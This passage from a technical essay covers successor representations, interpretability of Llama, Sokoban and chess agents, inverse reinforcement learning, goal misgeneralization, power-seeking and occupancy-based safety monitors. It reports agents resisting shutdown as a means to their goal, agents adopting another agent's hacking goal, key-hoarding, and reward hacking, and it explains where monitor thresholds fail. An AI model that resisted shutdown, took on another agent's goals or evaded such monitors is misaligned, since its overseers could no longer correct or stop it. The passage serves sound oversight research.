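Suppose the delivery robot accepts any goal, and someone carries it back to S whenever it reaches a room. An engineer wants to know how often driving on from the corridor leads to the depot. She offers the robot a choice between two goals. It can wait first and then reach the depot on at most k of its next 100 drives, or it can drive first and then reach the depot on more than k of them. A competent robot picks the goal it is more likely to achieve, so its first action shows which goal is more likely. As she raises k from zero, the robot switches from driving first to waiting first when k is about 90. She learns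 that the probability of reaching the depot is about 0.9 without watching any trips.

For a transition with true probability P, the error of the estimate is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

Here n is the largest number of sub-goals the agent can handle in sequence, and δ is the largest proportion by which its success rate falls short of the best possible. With n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the error for P = 0.9 is at most 0.045. For an accident that happens one time in a thousand, the bound is 0.0047, almost five times the accident's probability. A very capable agent may therefore still have learned nothing about a rare accident.

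The theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many states, that the agent can get from any state to any other, and that the transition probabilities never change. It also assumes that the agent sees the whole state and doesn't act randomly. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes the last two conditions, though for random policies the proof needs δ below one half. The theorem doesn't extend to agents that pursue only immediate outcomes. Richens and colleagues prove that nothing about the transition probabilities can be recovered from such an agent's choices, if it is optimal.

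They also tested the method in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing. But the average error was low, and it fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

This procedure recovers one-step probabilities, from which the engineer would have to compute the successor matrix herself, and small errors can grow in that computation. If the robot has a 5% chance per step of leaving a room and she estimates 2%, then at γ = 0.99 she would calculate an expected discounted stay of 34 steps instead of 17.

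Richens and colleagues stress that their theorem doesn't show that the agent uses the recovered model to plan. Their procedure also recovers a model of the real environment, which may differ from what the agent expects. If we instead assume that the agent is competent by the standards of its own model, the same procedure recovers that model. On the morning of the pallet, the procedure would then still give 90% for the depot, the figure the robot acts on.

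### Llama reads a random walk

A basic language model is trained to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word), without rewards or goals of this kind. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024) tested whether one such model, Llama 3 70B, nevertheless computes something like a successor representation as it reads.

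A random walk on a graph generated a list of 401 words. The graph had 15 words in three communities of five, and two words in each community had links to the other communities. Each word was linked to four others, all equally likely to come next, so no predictor could be right more than 25% of the time on average. Over 20 walks, each with its own set of words, Llama predicted the next word correctly 24.3% of the time, and it reached that 25% ceiling after about 100 steps.

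A model could achieve this by remembering which words had followed which, without representing the communities. But when the researchers plotted Llama's internal activity for each word, the communities gradually appeared across its 80 processing blocks. From about block 20 on, a simple classifier could also pick out the words that link communities, a distinction that isn't necessary for predicting the next word.

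They used sparse autoencoders to look for an SR in this activity. Each block of Llama represents a token with 8,192 numbers, each of which usually helps represent many unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that translates these numbers into another list of numbers, called latents, and then reconstructs the originals from them. Its training penalizes both reconstruction errors and the total size of the latents. Most latents are therefore zero at any moment, and each one tends to have a more specific meaning than any of the original numbers.

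The researchers then ran two simple learners on the same walks. One learned M by the TD rule at γ = 0.99, and the other estimated P by counting transitions. For each word, the researchers looked for the latent that best tracked that word's column in each learner's table, and they averaged these best correlations. They did the same for the error signals, which are TD errors for the first learner and surprise at the next word for the second. The highest correlations in any block were:

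| Learner | Correlation with its table | Correlation with its error signal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Successor representation, learned by TD | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| Transition matrix, learned by counting | 0.49 | 0.18 |

Switching off one latent in block 64, the one that correlated most strongly with the TD error, lowered Llama's accuracy from 24.3% to 18.9%. Guessing among the 15 words would be right 6.7% of the time, so Llama kept about 70% of its advantage over guessing. The communities became distorted in the next block, and the correlations with the SR weakened. The correlations with the TD error soon recovered.

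### How much this shows

The 0.62 figure is the best match from a search through many latents, so it overstates how closely a typical part of Llama resembles an SR. The gap between 0.62 and 0.49 is more informative because the researchers searched for both tables in the same way. The gap between the error signals is harder to interpret. Unlike the surprise signal, the TD error for "cake" includes a term that equals 1 whenever the walk is at "cake", so a latent that only detects the current word might correlate with it.

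A latent that detected just one word could not explain the fall in accuracy, though, because losing it would affect only about one prediction in fifteen and leave accuracy at 22.7% or more. The intervention itself could also have lowered accuracy, since it replaces Llama's activity with the autoencoder's imperfect reconstruction. Demircan and colleagues checked for this kind of problem in two other tasks, which did involve rewards. In one, Llama chose between left and right for points, and in the other it predicted the moves of an agent in a grid. Switching off latents that tracked TD errors made Llama worse at both tasks, while switching off unrelated latents had little effect. They report no such control for the graph task.

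The links in the graph also run both ways, so the words that tend to follow "cake" also tend to precede it, in the same proportions. A fading record of recent words would therefore match M on average without any prediction. In the experiment with dots on a screen, Ekman and colleagues could separate memory from prediction because their sequences ran in one direction. A graph with one-way links would make the same test possible for Llama.

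Even a perfect match would be of limited use to an overseer. The researchers trained a separate set of autoencoders for each task, and they could identify the right latents only because they could compute the true SR themselves. Llama also had no control over the walk, so any prediction it made was an estimate of where the walk would go, unrelated to any goal of its own.

### Copying or mapping?

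A transformer, the type of network used for most language models, can in principle carry out TD learning as it reads. *Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes parameters with which each layer performs one TD update on the transitions in the text. Llama may not do anything like this, and a simpler mechanism might explain much of what Demircan and colleagues found.

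The debate has centred on a related task from Park, Lee and colleagues (2025, *ICLR*). A smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, reads a random walk on a four-by-four grid of words, and its average activities for the words come to form a grid as well. Park and colleagues concluded that the model reorganizes its representations to match the grid, and that this lets it predict valid next words.

In *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*, Arditi (2026) attributes both effects to copying. Attention heads are the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens. Some, called previous-word heads, copy information about each word into the representation of the next one. Others, called induction heads, find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy what came after it. Together they can predict valid neighbours without a map. With all heads working,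 the model gave about 90% of its probability to valid next words. Switching off the 32 strongest induction heads lowered this to about 40%, and switching off the 32 strongest previous-word heads lowered it to about 30%. Switching off 32 random heads lowered it only to about 85%.

Copying the previous word could also produce the grid. Arditi gave each word a random list of numbers, E, and added the average of its neighbours' lists. The grid appeared after one round of this. The result is E + PE = (I + P)E, and I + P is the first two terms of the series M = I + γP + γ²P² + … with γ = 1. So a network that only mixes each word with the one before it partly resembles an SR. Arditi notes that this doesn't explain why the grid appears only after many words. The experiments also did not examine the latents that Demircan and colleagues found.

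The model seems to use the grid as well as copying, even if copying helps to build the grid. In *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?*, Ransome (2026) removed the three dimensions of activity that held most of the grid. The probability on valid words fell from 89% to 70%, while removing three random dimensions had no effect. With the 32 strongest copying heads already off, removing the grid lowered this probability from 28% to 20%.

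Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, mixed walks on a grid with walks on a ring made from the same 16 words. When the mix was equal, they recovered both shapes from separate directions in the model's activity. They also took the activity from a run on the grid and inserted it into a run on the ring. This made the model favour grid neighbours, including pairs that had never appeared together in the ring text.

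They conclude that the model both copies and infers structure. But the activity they transferred came from a run that had read the grid text, so it could have carried copied pairs. The scaled distance between linked words should also shrink as the model reads more, but it rose from 0.785 to 0.828, although this change is within the margin of error.

Whatever produces these maps, models may be unable to use them for anything else. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) found similar maps in four open models from the Gemma and OLMo families. They then gave the models examples of a rule, such as "answer with the word two squares below", and asked them to apply it to a new word. The models did poorly in most versions of this test and reached about 40% on the four-by-four grid. When the prompt listed each word's coordinates,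 some exceeded 75%, so the rule itself was not the main difficulty. An overseer who decoded such a map could easily overestimate how much it affected the model's answers.

### Plans in networks that play games

The evidence that networks use their predictions is stronger in games. In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets in a small maze and can easily make the puzzle unsolvable. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied an agent that had learned the game by trial and error, without a built-in model of it. They trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict from the agent's activity at each square whether the agent would later push a box off that square, and in which direction the next such push would go. These probes did far better than probes given only the board.

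The decoded pushes usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets. As the agent computed, it extended these paths from both ends and sometimes abandoned one that wouldn't work. Bush and colleagues could also write a different plan into the agent's activity and get the agent to carry it out. This shows that the agent acts on its prediction. The work on place cells lacks this kind of evidence.

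*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) found something similar in Leela Chess Zero. The researchers used only Leela's policy network, which picks a move without searching through future positions. To find positions that might require looking ahead, they kept the 22,500 of 900,000 puzzles that Leela solved but a weaker version did not. On these puzzles, a probe could decode the best move two turns later, after the opponent's reply, with 92% accuracy.

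They also replaced Leela's activity at one square with its activity from a slightly altered position. Doing this at the square where that later move would land lowered the probability of the correct first move from, say, 50% to 13%. Leaving aside the square where the position was altered and the first move's destination, which matter for obvious reasons, the same change at the most influential other square would lower it only to about 37%. Switching off a single connection from the later move's square to the first move's square could cut the probability from 50% to below 18% in more than a tenth of the puzzles.

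These results come from puzzles chosen to favour look-ahead, so they don't show how often Leela uses it. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found that Leela can process positions up to seven moves ahead and considers several lines of play, but that this varies greatly between positions. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) presents cases in which Leela's learned preferences override its look-ahead, so an overseer who decoded only the look-ahead would predict the wrong move.

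A plan and a successor representation give different information about the same future. The delivery robot's plan might be "corridor, then depot". It leaves out the side room, which the robot doesn't intend to visit, while the successor row at γ = 0.9 has 0.81 there. The row is better for judging the risk of an accident, but it doesn't show the order of the visits or which actions the robot intends to take. The Sokoban probes give directions but no probabilities, and they don't distinguish a push on the next move from one thirty moves later. Leela's later move depends on the opponent's reply, whereas a successor row would average over the opponent's possible replies.

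### What would count as a successor representation for a language-model agent

Looking for a successor representation in a language-model agent requires a definition of a state. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the prompt plus everything written so far. This keeps all the information the model has, but the agent never returns to a state because the text keeps getting longer. If one token is one step, the entry for a text k tokens longer is γᵏ times the probability that the agent writes exactly that text, so an overseer would learn nothing about outcomes from a table of these entries.

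She would do better to count events, such as "the agent has deleted a backup". This turns the problem into one of successor features, and she would have to think of the backup in advance. The text may also omit facts that affect what happens next. Deleting this backup is much more serious if a colleague has already removed the other copies, but the agent's text might look exactly the same in both cases.

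The policy is equally hard to identify. A language model assigns probabilities to the next token whoever is writing, and these determine its own behaviour only when it is the writer. A decoded prediction could therefore concern the user, the author of a web page or the agent itself. The agent's policy also depends on its instructions, its tools and how randomly it samples, so the same network has a different successor representation in each setting.

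The horizon depends on what counts as a step. Suppose a task takes 50 tool calls of 1,000 tokens each. If γ = 0.99 per token, the last event has a weight of about 10⁻²¹⁸, and the prediction covers little more than a paragraph. If γ = 0.99 per tool call, its weight is 0.61. A researcher who found a successor representation at the per-token scale would learn almost nothing about where the task was heading.

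Some widely used methods for training reasoning models have no value network, so training may leave no explicit prediction to examine. These methods sample several answers to the same question and reinforce the ones that score above average. The results on TD features don't apply here, because nothing in this kind of training learns from its own later predictions. Even a value network would not help much, since it would give only the expected reward.

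The remaining sources of evidence are the model's internal activity, its written reasoning, and what an overseer can learn by running it many times. *The LLM Already Knows* (2025) uses TD learning to train a separate model to estimate expected reward from a language model's activity. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* compares sampled completions before and after each paragraph, and reports neurons that track large changes in the chance of a correct answer. In both cases, the researchers supply the prediction target, and the result is a single number about success.

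The same methods could predict an event instead of a reward. An engineer could sample many continuations, record those in which the agent deletes a backup, and train a probe to predict the deletion from the model's activity beforehand. If the probe worked, it would show that the activity contains information about the deletion. To find out whether the agent acts on that information, she would have to change the activity, as Bush and colleagues did in Sokoban, and see whether the agent still deletes the backup.

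## Whether expected states reveal an agent's aims

Suppose the engineer changes the agent's activity and finds that it acts on its prediction that it will delete a backup. She still doesn't know whether the agent wants the backup gone, needs the disk space for something else, or expects to delete it by accident. She can't learn this from a row of expected states, because the row covers only current circumstances, and she would need to see what the agent does when they change.

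### One row, three aims

A corridor has five cells in a line, with a coin in cell 5. Three agents start in cell 1. The coin agent wants the coin, and its journey ends wherever it takes it. The cell agent wants to be in cell 5, with or without a coin. The rightward agent wants to get as far to the right as it can. All three move one cell to the right per step and then stay in cell 5, so at γ = 0.9 they have the same row for cell 1. The rows differ only when somebody changes the corridor:

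| Agent | Coin in cell 5 | Coin moved to cell 3 | Coin in cell 5, two cells added on the right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coin agent | 1, 0.9, 0.81, 0.729, 6.561 | 1, 0.9, 8.1, 0, 0 | 1, 0.9, 0.81, 0.729, 6.561, 0, 0 |
| Cell agent | 1, 0.9, 0.81, 0.729, 6.561 | 1, 0.9, 0.81, 0.729, 6.561 | 1, 0.9, 0.81, 0.729, 6.561, 0, 0 |
| Rightward agent | 1, 0.9, 0.81, 0.729, 6.561 | 1, 0.9, 0.81, 0.729, 6.561 | 1, 0.9, 0.81, 0.729, 0.656, 0.590, 5.314 |

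Moving the coin distinguishes the coin agent from the other two, and lengthening the corridor distinguishes the rightward agent from the other two. Making both changes at once distinguishes all three, because they stop in cells 3, 5 and 7.

These rows describe what the agents do after they have noticed the change. A row the coin agent stored earlier would be out of date, as the delivery robot's was on the morning of the pallet. The overseer has to run or simulate the agent in the new corridor, because data from the original corridor won't help her, however much she has.

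### Many rewards fit one policy

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) tries to work out an agent's rewards from its behaviour. Its basic theorem comes from Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, and Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, state it in a form that contains the successor matrix M. A policy with one-step chances P is optimal for rewards R exactly when, for every action a,

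(P − Pₐ)MR ≥ 0.

Here Pₐ contains the one-step transition probabilities if the agent takes action a instead. In each state, the formula subtracts the visits the agent would expect after the rejected action from those it expects after its chosen action, then multiplies the difference by the rewards. The result must not be negative.

In cell 3 of the corridor, moving right takes the agent to cell 4, whose row is 0, 0, 0, 1, 9. Staying for one step keeps it in cell 3, whose row is 0, 0, 1, 0.9, 8.1. The difference is 0, 0, −1, 0.1, 0.9, so moving right is at least as good if R₃ ≤ 0.1R₄ + 0.9R₅. If cell 4 is worth nothing, the agent could value cell 3 up to 90% as much as cell 5 and still go straight past it.

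Many rewards satisfy all the conditions for this corridor. The agent might get a point per step in cell 5 and nothing elsewhere, or 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 points in the five cells, or a penalty everywhere except cell 5. It might also get nothing anywhere, since any behaviour is then optimal. Amin and Singh separate a harmless ambiguity from a serious one. The harmless ambiguity is that doubling every reward, or adding the same amount to each, doesn't change what the agent does in any environment. The serious one is between rewards that produce the same behaviour here but would produce different behaviour somewhere else.

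Even a copy of the agent's reward function could mislead an overseer. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) characterizes the changes to a reward function that leave the optimal policies the same. One of them is potential shaping, in which the agent gets a bonus for entering a state and loses it, adjusted for the discount, when it leaves. These gains and losses cancel along every route. A large bonus for entering cell 3 would therefore not affect where the agent went, though an overseer who saw it might think the agent wanted to be there.

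So far, this assumes the observer knows what the agent believes. Levine (2026) points out in *Math for AI Safety* that without further assumptions, nobody can recover both an agent's goal and its model of the world from behaviour alone, because many combinations of goal and model fit the same behaviour. An agent that walks past a coin in cell 3 may not want it, or may not recognize it as a coin.

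### Waypoints, side effects and useful places

In the original corridor, cell 4 has an entry of 0.729, although it need not be a goal for any of the three agents. A waypoint can even account for most of a row's total. At γ = 0.9, a robot that waits 20 steps for a lift, then reaches its customer and stays there, spends 88% of its discounted time waiting.

The row of expected states also includes side effects. In an example from *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. He would no longer want to start the fire if he were going to get the money anyway, but he still would if the car were going to be destroyed anyway. By the paper's test, he therefore intends to get the money but not to destroy the car, though he expects both.

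Under the same test, necessary steps also count as intended. A robot that fetches coffee intends to get the beans and to resist anyone who tries to switch it off before it finishes, because it would skip either step if the result were guaranteed. An overseer would want to know about the resistance even if the robot only cares about coffee. For some purposes, she doesn't need to know an agent's aim. *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (2021) describes the legal idea of oblique intent, under which people also intend the extremely likely side effects of what they set out to do. By that standard, Bob's expectation that the car will burn is enough to establish that he intends it.

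Some states are useful for almost any aim, so heading for them is weak evidence of a particular one. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, make this idea exact using discounted state visits. For a given state, they consider the successor rows that the agent could obtain by following different policies. Each reward function has a best row, which gives the highest value. The power of a state s is the average of these highest values over many reward functions, leaving out the reward for the present state and rescaling:

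Power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average over R of [V\*(s) − R(s)]

V\*(s) is the highest value the agent can get from s with rewards R. Suppose the reward in each state is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent that has been shut down stays in one state forever and gets 0.5 per step on average, so that state has a power of 0.5. If the agent can stay where it is or move to a second state and stay there, it picks the one with the higher reward, which averages 0.67. If it can visit the second state but has to return on the next step, the power at γ = 0.9 is 0.59.

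Turner and colleagues prove that in environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to keep more options open, which includes avoiding shutdown. "Most" here means most of the ways to shuffle the rewards among the states. An overseer who predicts that an agent will go to a charging point or a junction therefore learns little about what it will do next.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, doubts that this result predicts how real agents will behave. He imagines replacing the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. With ten such states, and freedom to move between them or stay put, Dreamland would have a power of 0.91. By Turner and colleagues' reasoning, most agents should then choose to go there. If a sensible agent would treat all ten states as equivalent to being shut down,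 then counting states is a poor guide to its behaviour. He also argues that we can learn little about what an agent will do with the rewards it has from what it would do if they were shuffled.

Both objections are good arguments against forecasting that a trained agent will seek power. They are weaker against the point about evidence, which requires only that many of the aims an overseer considers plausible would lead the agent to the same states.

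### When training leaves the aim open

The corridor is a simplified version of an experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021). The researchers trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. They call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that in a new situation the agent keeps its skills but pursues a goal other than the one rewarded in training.

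Researchers let the agent pass through the wall to test whether it was heading for the wall or just moving right. It kept going right in all 114 cases where it reached the wall. But its critic, the part of the network that estimates value, gave the highest values to positions just before the wall. These estimates guide the policy's training, though the agent doesn't use them to choose actions. An overseer who relied on them would have wrongly concluded that the agent was heading for the wall.

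In another game, the agent needed keys to open chests, and only the chests earned rewards. It trained on levels with twice as many chests as keys. When keys instead outnumbered chests two to one, it went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Collecting keys had been useful in training, and the agent now pursued them for their own sake.

Placing the coin at a random location in just 2% of the training levels made the agent much more likely to go for it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) describes the general danger as training an agent mostly on levels that don't distinguish the goal from a substitute, then moving it to levels that mostly do. *The Impossibility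 of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls the underlying problem goal-environment ambiguity.

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) found that the aims agents pick up this way can be fairly consistent. They trained 108 agents to find a coloured shape in a maze, then trained most of them to find a second one. They then placed each agent in mazes with two objects, using all 276 pairs of 24 objects, some with colours or shapes that no agent had trained on. They gave each object a single score per agent, and these scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often in 89.7% of held-out pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Agents also kept some of their attraction to the first goal after training on the second.

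It is hard to guess in advance which feature an agent will pick up. Brown and Young's agents generally favoured shape over colour. But when Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line and then offered it a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem 89% of the time. Brown and Young also built a simple model that predicts an agent's preferences from its training history. An overseer who has that history may therefore learn something about the agent's aims that she couldn't learn from its expected states in the training environment.

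Thorstad objects that many examples of goal misgeneralization rely on very simple systems. Any current language model can explain why hoarding keys and ignoring chests would be a mistake, and he expects misgeneralization to become rarer as systems train on a wider range of situations. He accepts that some will occur, but argues that no known example comes close to the kind that would lead to human disempowerment.

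The point about simple systems is fair for the experiments above, which used small networks in games and mazes. However, a model that can explain a mistake may still make it, and capable agents have since adopted goals that no person gave them. Levine cites the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, in which hundreds of AI agents adopted another AI agent's goal of hacking the site. This failure differed from the one in CoinRun because the goal came from another agent during the task, not from ambiguous training.

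### What changed circumstances can identify

Levine suggests testing a thermostat by wiring it to an air conditioner instead of a heater. The thermostat then makes a cold room colder, because it responds to a fall in temperature by running the air conditioner. It moves the room toward its set temperature only while the rest of the system works as before.

An overseer can test a suspected aim in the same way, by changing the route to it and recomputing the expected states. Suppose she opens a door from S straight to the depot. Once the delivery robot knows about the door, its row for S changes from 1, 0.9, 7.29, 0.81 to 1, 0, 9, 0. The entries for the corridor and the side room fall to zero, but the depot's does not, so the corridor was only a means of reaching the depot and the side room was incidental.

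If she can't change anything, she can still compare the chosen action with a rejected one, as in the IRL theorem and the contrastive explanations discussed earlier. At S, the delivery robot expects 0, 1, 8.1, 0.9 after driving on and 1, 0.9, 7.29, 0.81 after waiting one step. The difference is −1, 0.1, 0.81, 0.09. The corridor nearly cancels out because the robot passes through it either way. But both rooms remain, in a ratio of nine to one, and the side-room robot has exactly the same difference. Comparing actions can filter out waypoints that the alternatives share, but it can't separate a goal from a side effect that always comes with it.

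Changing distances can also show how strongly an agent wants something. Suppose an agent values cell 3 half as much as the last cell and gets nothing in the other cells. It goes past cell 3 if the last cell is at most seven steps further on, because 0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53, which is more than half. At eight steps, it stops in cell 3, because 0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48. An engineer who keeps lengthening that stretch of corridor will find that cell 3 is worth between 48% and 53% as much to the agent as the last cell. In the original corridor, she could have learned only that it was worth no more than 90%.

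Amin and Singh prove that an experimenter who can rearrange the environment at will can identify the reward in every state, up to the harmless changes of scale and starting point. Their method has three steps:

1. Offer the agent choices between pairs of states, many pairs at a time, and keep the winners until only the best state is left.
2. Find the worst state in the same way.
3. For every other state, offer a choice between staying there and a gamble between the best and worst states. Adjust the odds until the agent is indifferent.

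With 100 states, this takes about 21 experiments to estimate every reward to within 1% of the range. Few real environments can be rearranged so freely, so Amin and Singh also tried a version in which the experimenter can only build walls in a ten-by-ten maze. One square was worth 10 points, five were worth 1 point and the rest were worth nothing. With only one layout, the largest error in the estimated rewards was more than 5 points, even with the best layout and settings they tried. After 25 random layouts it was 0.97, and after 25 layouts chosen to rule out as many remaining possibilities as they could, it was 0.27.

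These results assume the agent acts optimally in each new layout, its rewards stay the same, and the experimenter sees what it would do in every square. Two layouts may not be enough to identify the rewards. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) shows that an agent's optimal policies in two environments can determine its rewards up to a constant, but only if the environments differ enough. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows that when the environments are too similar, rewards that explain the behaviour in both can still lead to a poor policy in a third. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) derive limits on how well anyone can predict an agent in a new environment from its past behaviour, assuming the agent acts on a model of the world.

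The result also depends on whether the agent can learn during the test. The side-room robot would use a new door from S only after learning where it led, so a frozen copy that can't learn may drive past the door. The frozen copy shows what the robot would do on the first morning, and a copy that continues to learn shows what its rewards will eventually lead it to do. An engineer could run both copies in a simulator before changing the real wall, but she would need the robot's reward signal to run the learning copy.

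### Inferring reward weights from successor features

An observer can sometimes measure the strength of a preference without changing the environment, if the agent's choices are slightly random. Suppose the courier robot must commit at junction A to one of its two complete routes, and the engineer knows everything about its rewards except the weight it puts on the restricted zone. Without that weight, the hurried route is worth about 2.7 more than the cautious one. If the robot always takes the cautious route, the engineer learns only that the weight is −2.7 or lower.

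If the robot takes the cautious route 90% of the time, she can estimate the zone's weight. A common assumption in IRL is that the probability of a choice grows exponentially with its value. Odds of nine to one then mean that the cautious route is worth ln 9 ≈ 2.2 more, so the zone must have a weight of about −4.9. If she didn't know the weights on energy and parcels either, she would have three unknowns and would need to watch the robot make other kinds of choices.

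*Basis for Intentions* (Abdulhai, Jaques and Levine, 2022) uses this idea in a method called BASIS. The observer first practises several tasks in the same environment, learning features φ, successor features ψ and reward weights w for each task. It then watches a demonstrator with an unknown goal. It starts with the average of the weights it learned in practice, then adjusts w and ψ so that ψ·w makes the demonstrator's actions likely, while keeping ψ consistent with φ. The inferred reward is φ·w. *PsiPhi-Learning* (2021) also estimates other agents' successor features and preferences from demonstrations without rewards, but learns a new set of successor features for each agent.

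In a fruit-picking game, the demonstrator preferred red fruit 80% of the time and orange fruit 20%, a mixture the observer had never practised. After 100 demonstrations, BASIS predicted the demonstrator's rewards better than the competing methods did after 1,000. But a policy trained on the inferred rewards still earned only 25 points after 10,000 demonstrations, compared with the demonstrator's 40. In a driving simulator, BASIS kept to the demonstrator's preferred lane 80% of the time, compared with 60% for the best competing method.

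BASIS assumes that the demonstrator acts in the same environment, that it usually chooses well, and that the practice tasks are relevant to its goal. The last assumption is the hardest for an overseer to meet, because she worries most about goals that nobody thought to cover in the practice tasks. The features may leave out what such a goal concerns, as with the open fire door. Because the features are learned, an inferred weight also may not correspond to anything she can name.

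### Testing a language-model agent

Before looking for an agent's goal, one might ask how far it is pursuing one at all. Langosco and colleagues estimate the probability that a run came from an agent pursuing some reward rather than from an arbitrary fixed policy. In a small grid, this probability was above 99.9% for a policy that reliably headed for the wrong square, and 7% for one that got stuck when its starting point moved. They note that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, instead ask whether a policy is close to optimal for many sparse reward functions, which give rewards in only a few states.

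Failure at a task may also reflect a lack of ability. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) therefore measured how fully models use the abilities they have, and found that most of the models tested did not use theirs fully.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, combined tests of behaviour with probes of internal activity. They gave the language model GPT-OSS-20B a text map of a grid and told it to reach a goal square, one move at a time. They ran it ten times on each of 300 grids, which ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares and from open floors to mazes.

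The model's moves were optimal 97% of the time on the smallest grids and 79% of the time on the largest. Reflecting, rotating or transposing a grid, or swapping the start and goal squares, made no significant difference. These changes are similar to moving the coin, and the result rules out a simple habit such as always going right.

The researchers also placed a key in some grids. When the model needed the key to open a door, it succeeded every time. When they removed the door, the key became useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs. Of its wrong moves in those grids, 75% were towards the key. The researchers suggest that the model associates keys with progress in games. This behaviour resembles that of the agent that hoarded keys, though this model is far more capable and had clear instructions. The effect was also much weaker, and the model still reached the goal in 98.9%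 of these runs.

Arghal and colleagues then trained probes to reconstruct the map from the model's activity before it began to reason. The best probe identified about 70% of the squares correctly. It usually placed the goal near its true position but represented walls poorly. On average, 82.5% of the model's moves were optimal on the reconstructed map, compared with 87% on the real one. Of the moves that were not optimal on the real map, 58% were optimal on the reconstructed one. Arghal and colleagues take this as evidence that many mistakes come from a faulty picture of the grid rather than a failure to pursue the goal. This is plausible, but the 58% is hard to interpret without knowing how often a wrong move would fit the reconstructed map by chance. That rate could be high, because in an open grid two of the four possible moves often bring the agent closer to the goal.

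A second probe predicted the model's next ten moves. After the model had reasoned, the probe got the next move right 66% of the time, against 25% for guessing. Before the model reasoned, the probe got the next move right only 41.5% of the time but was better at predicting longer plans, getting the first five moves right in 7.3% of cases, against 0.1% for guessing. The evidence that the model uses this information is weak, because changing the activity in a single layer, at the positions where the probes read it, did not change the model's moves.

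An occupancy-based test would start from the squares the model is likely to visit, compare them across layouts, and look for an outcome that persists. It could reveal a goal that nobody had named. Arghal and colleagues instead start from a goal they gave the model and measure how well its behaviour fits, so they can detect an unexpected goal only through unexplained mistakes or through a test they thought to include, such as adding a key. In grids with two equally short routes, one of which had a useless key on it, the model picked up the key 67% of the time. Counting how often the model crossed the same square when the key wasn't there would help show how much of this was due to the key.

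Visit counts alone don't show whether an agent lacks an aim or has a mistaken belief, but a decoded map could help. If somebody moves a coin from cell 5 to cell 3 and the agent walks past it, the overseer could check whether the agent's map still shows the coin in cell 5 before concluding that the agent doesn't want it.

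## Raising an alarm from predicted states

A robot that hits a glass cabinet does the same damage whether it was heading for the side room or only passing through. An overseer who wants a warning can therefore ignore the robot's goals and consider only where it is likely to go. She still has to decide, from a row of predicted visits, whether to stop the robot.

### From a prediction to a decision

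A monitor of this kind works in four steps:

1. Predict how much discounted time the agent will spend in each state.
2. Compare the prediction with a list of forbidden states, or with the states visited by a reference policy, which is one that people already regard as acceptable.
3. Check whether the result is above a threshold.
4. If it is, warn somebody, block the action or, during training, take points off the agent's reward.

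At γ = 0.9, the delivery robot spends 8.1% of its discounted time in the side room. If the side room is on the forbidden list and the threshold is 5%, the alarm sounds every morning, because the robot takes the same risk each time. At a threshold of 10%, the same behavior never triggers it. A monitor that compares the robot with its usual policy sounds only when something changes, for example when the robot starts choosing its door at random and the share jumps to 40.5%. But this monitor also doesn't flag the usual 8.1%, so the choice of reference matters as much as the threshold.

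One sensible way to set the threshold is to compare costs. If stopping the robot costs $5 and a broken cabinet costs $1,000, stopping is worthwhile when the chance of breakage is above 0.5%. But this rule needs a probability, and a state's share of discounted time also depends on when the robot enters it. At γ = 0.9, a state that the robot is certain to enter and never leave has a share of 5.2% if entry is 28 steps away and 4.7% if it is 29 steps away. A threshold of 5% therefore gives at most 28 steps' warning at γ = 0.9, and at most 298 at γ = 0.99, even when the breakage is certain.

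### Comparing a policy with a reference

Researchers have mostly made this comparison to deal with reward hacking, in which an agent scores well on the reward its designers wrote without doing what they wanted. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) sets a test for detectors, using policies that control traffic or a simulated pandemic. Each detector gets a trusted policy that people have checked and must label others as acceptable or problematic. The test is easier than the real task because it leaves out ambiguous policies.

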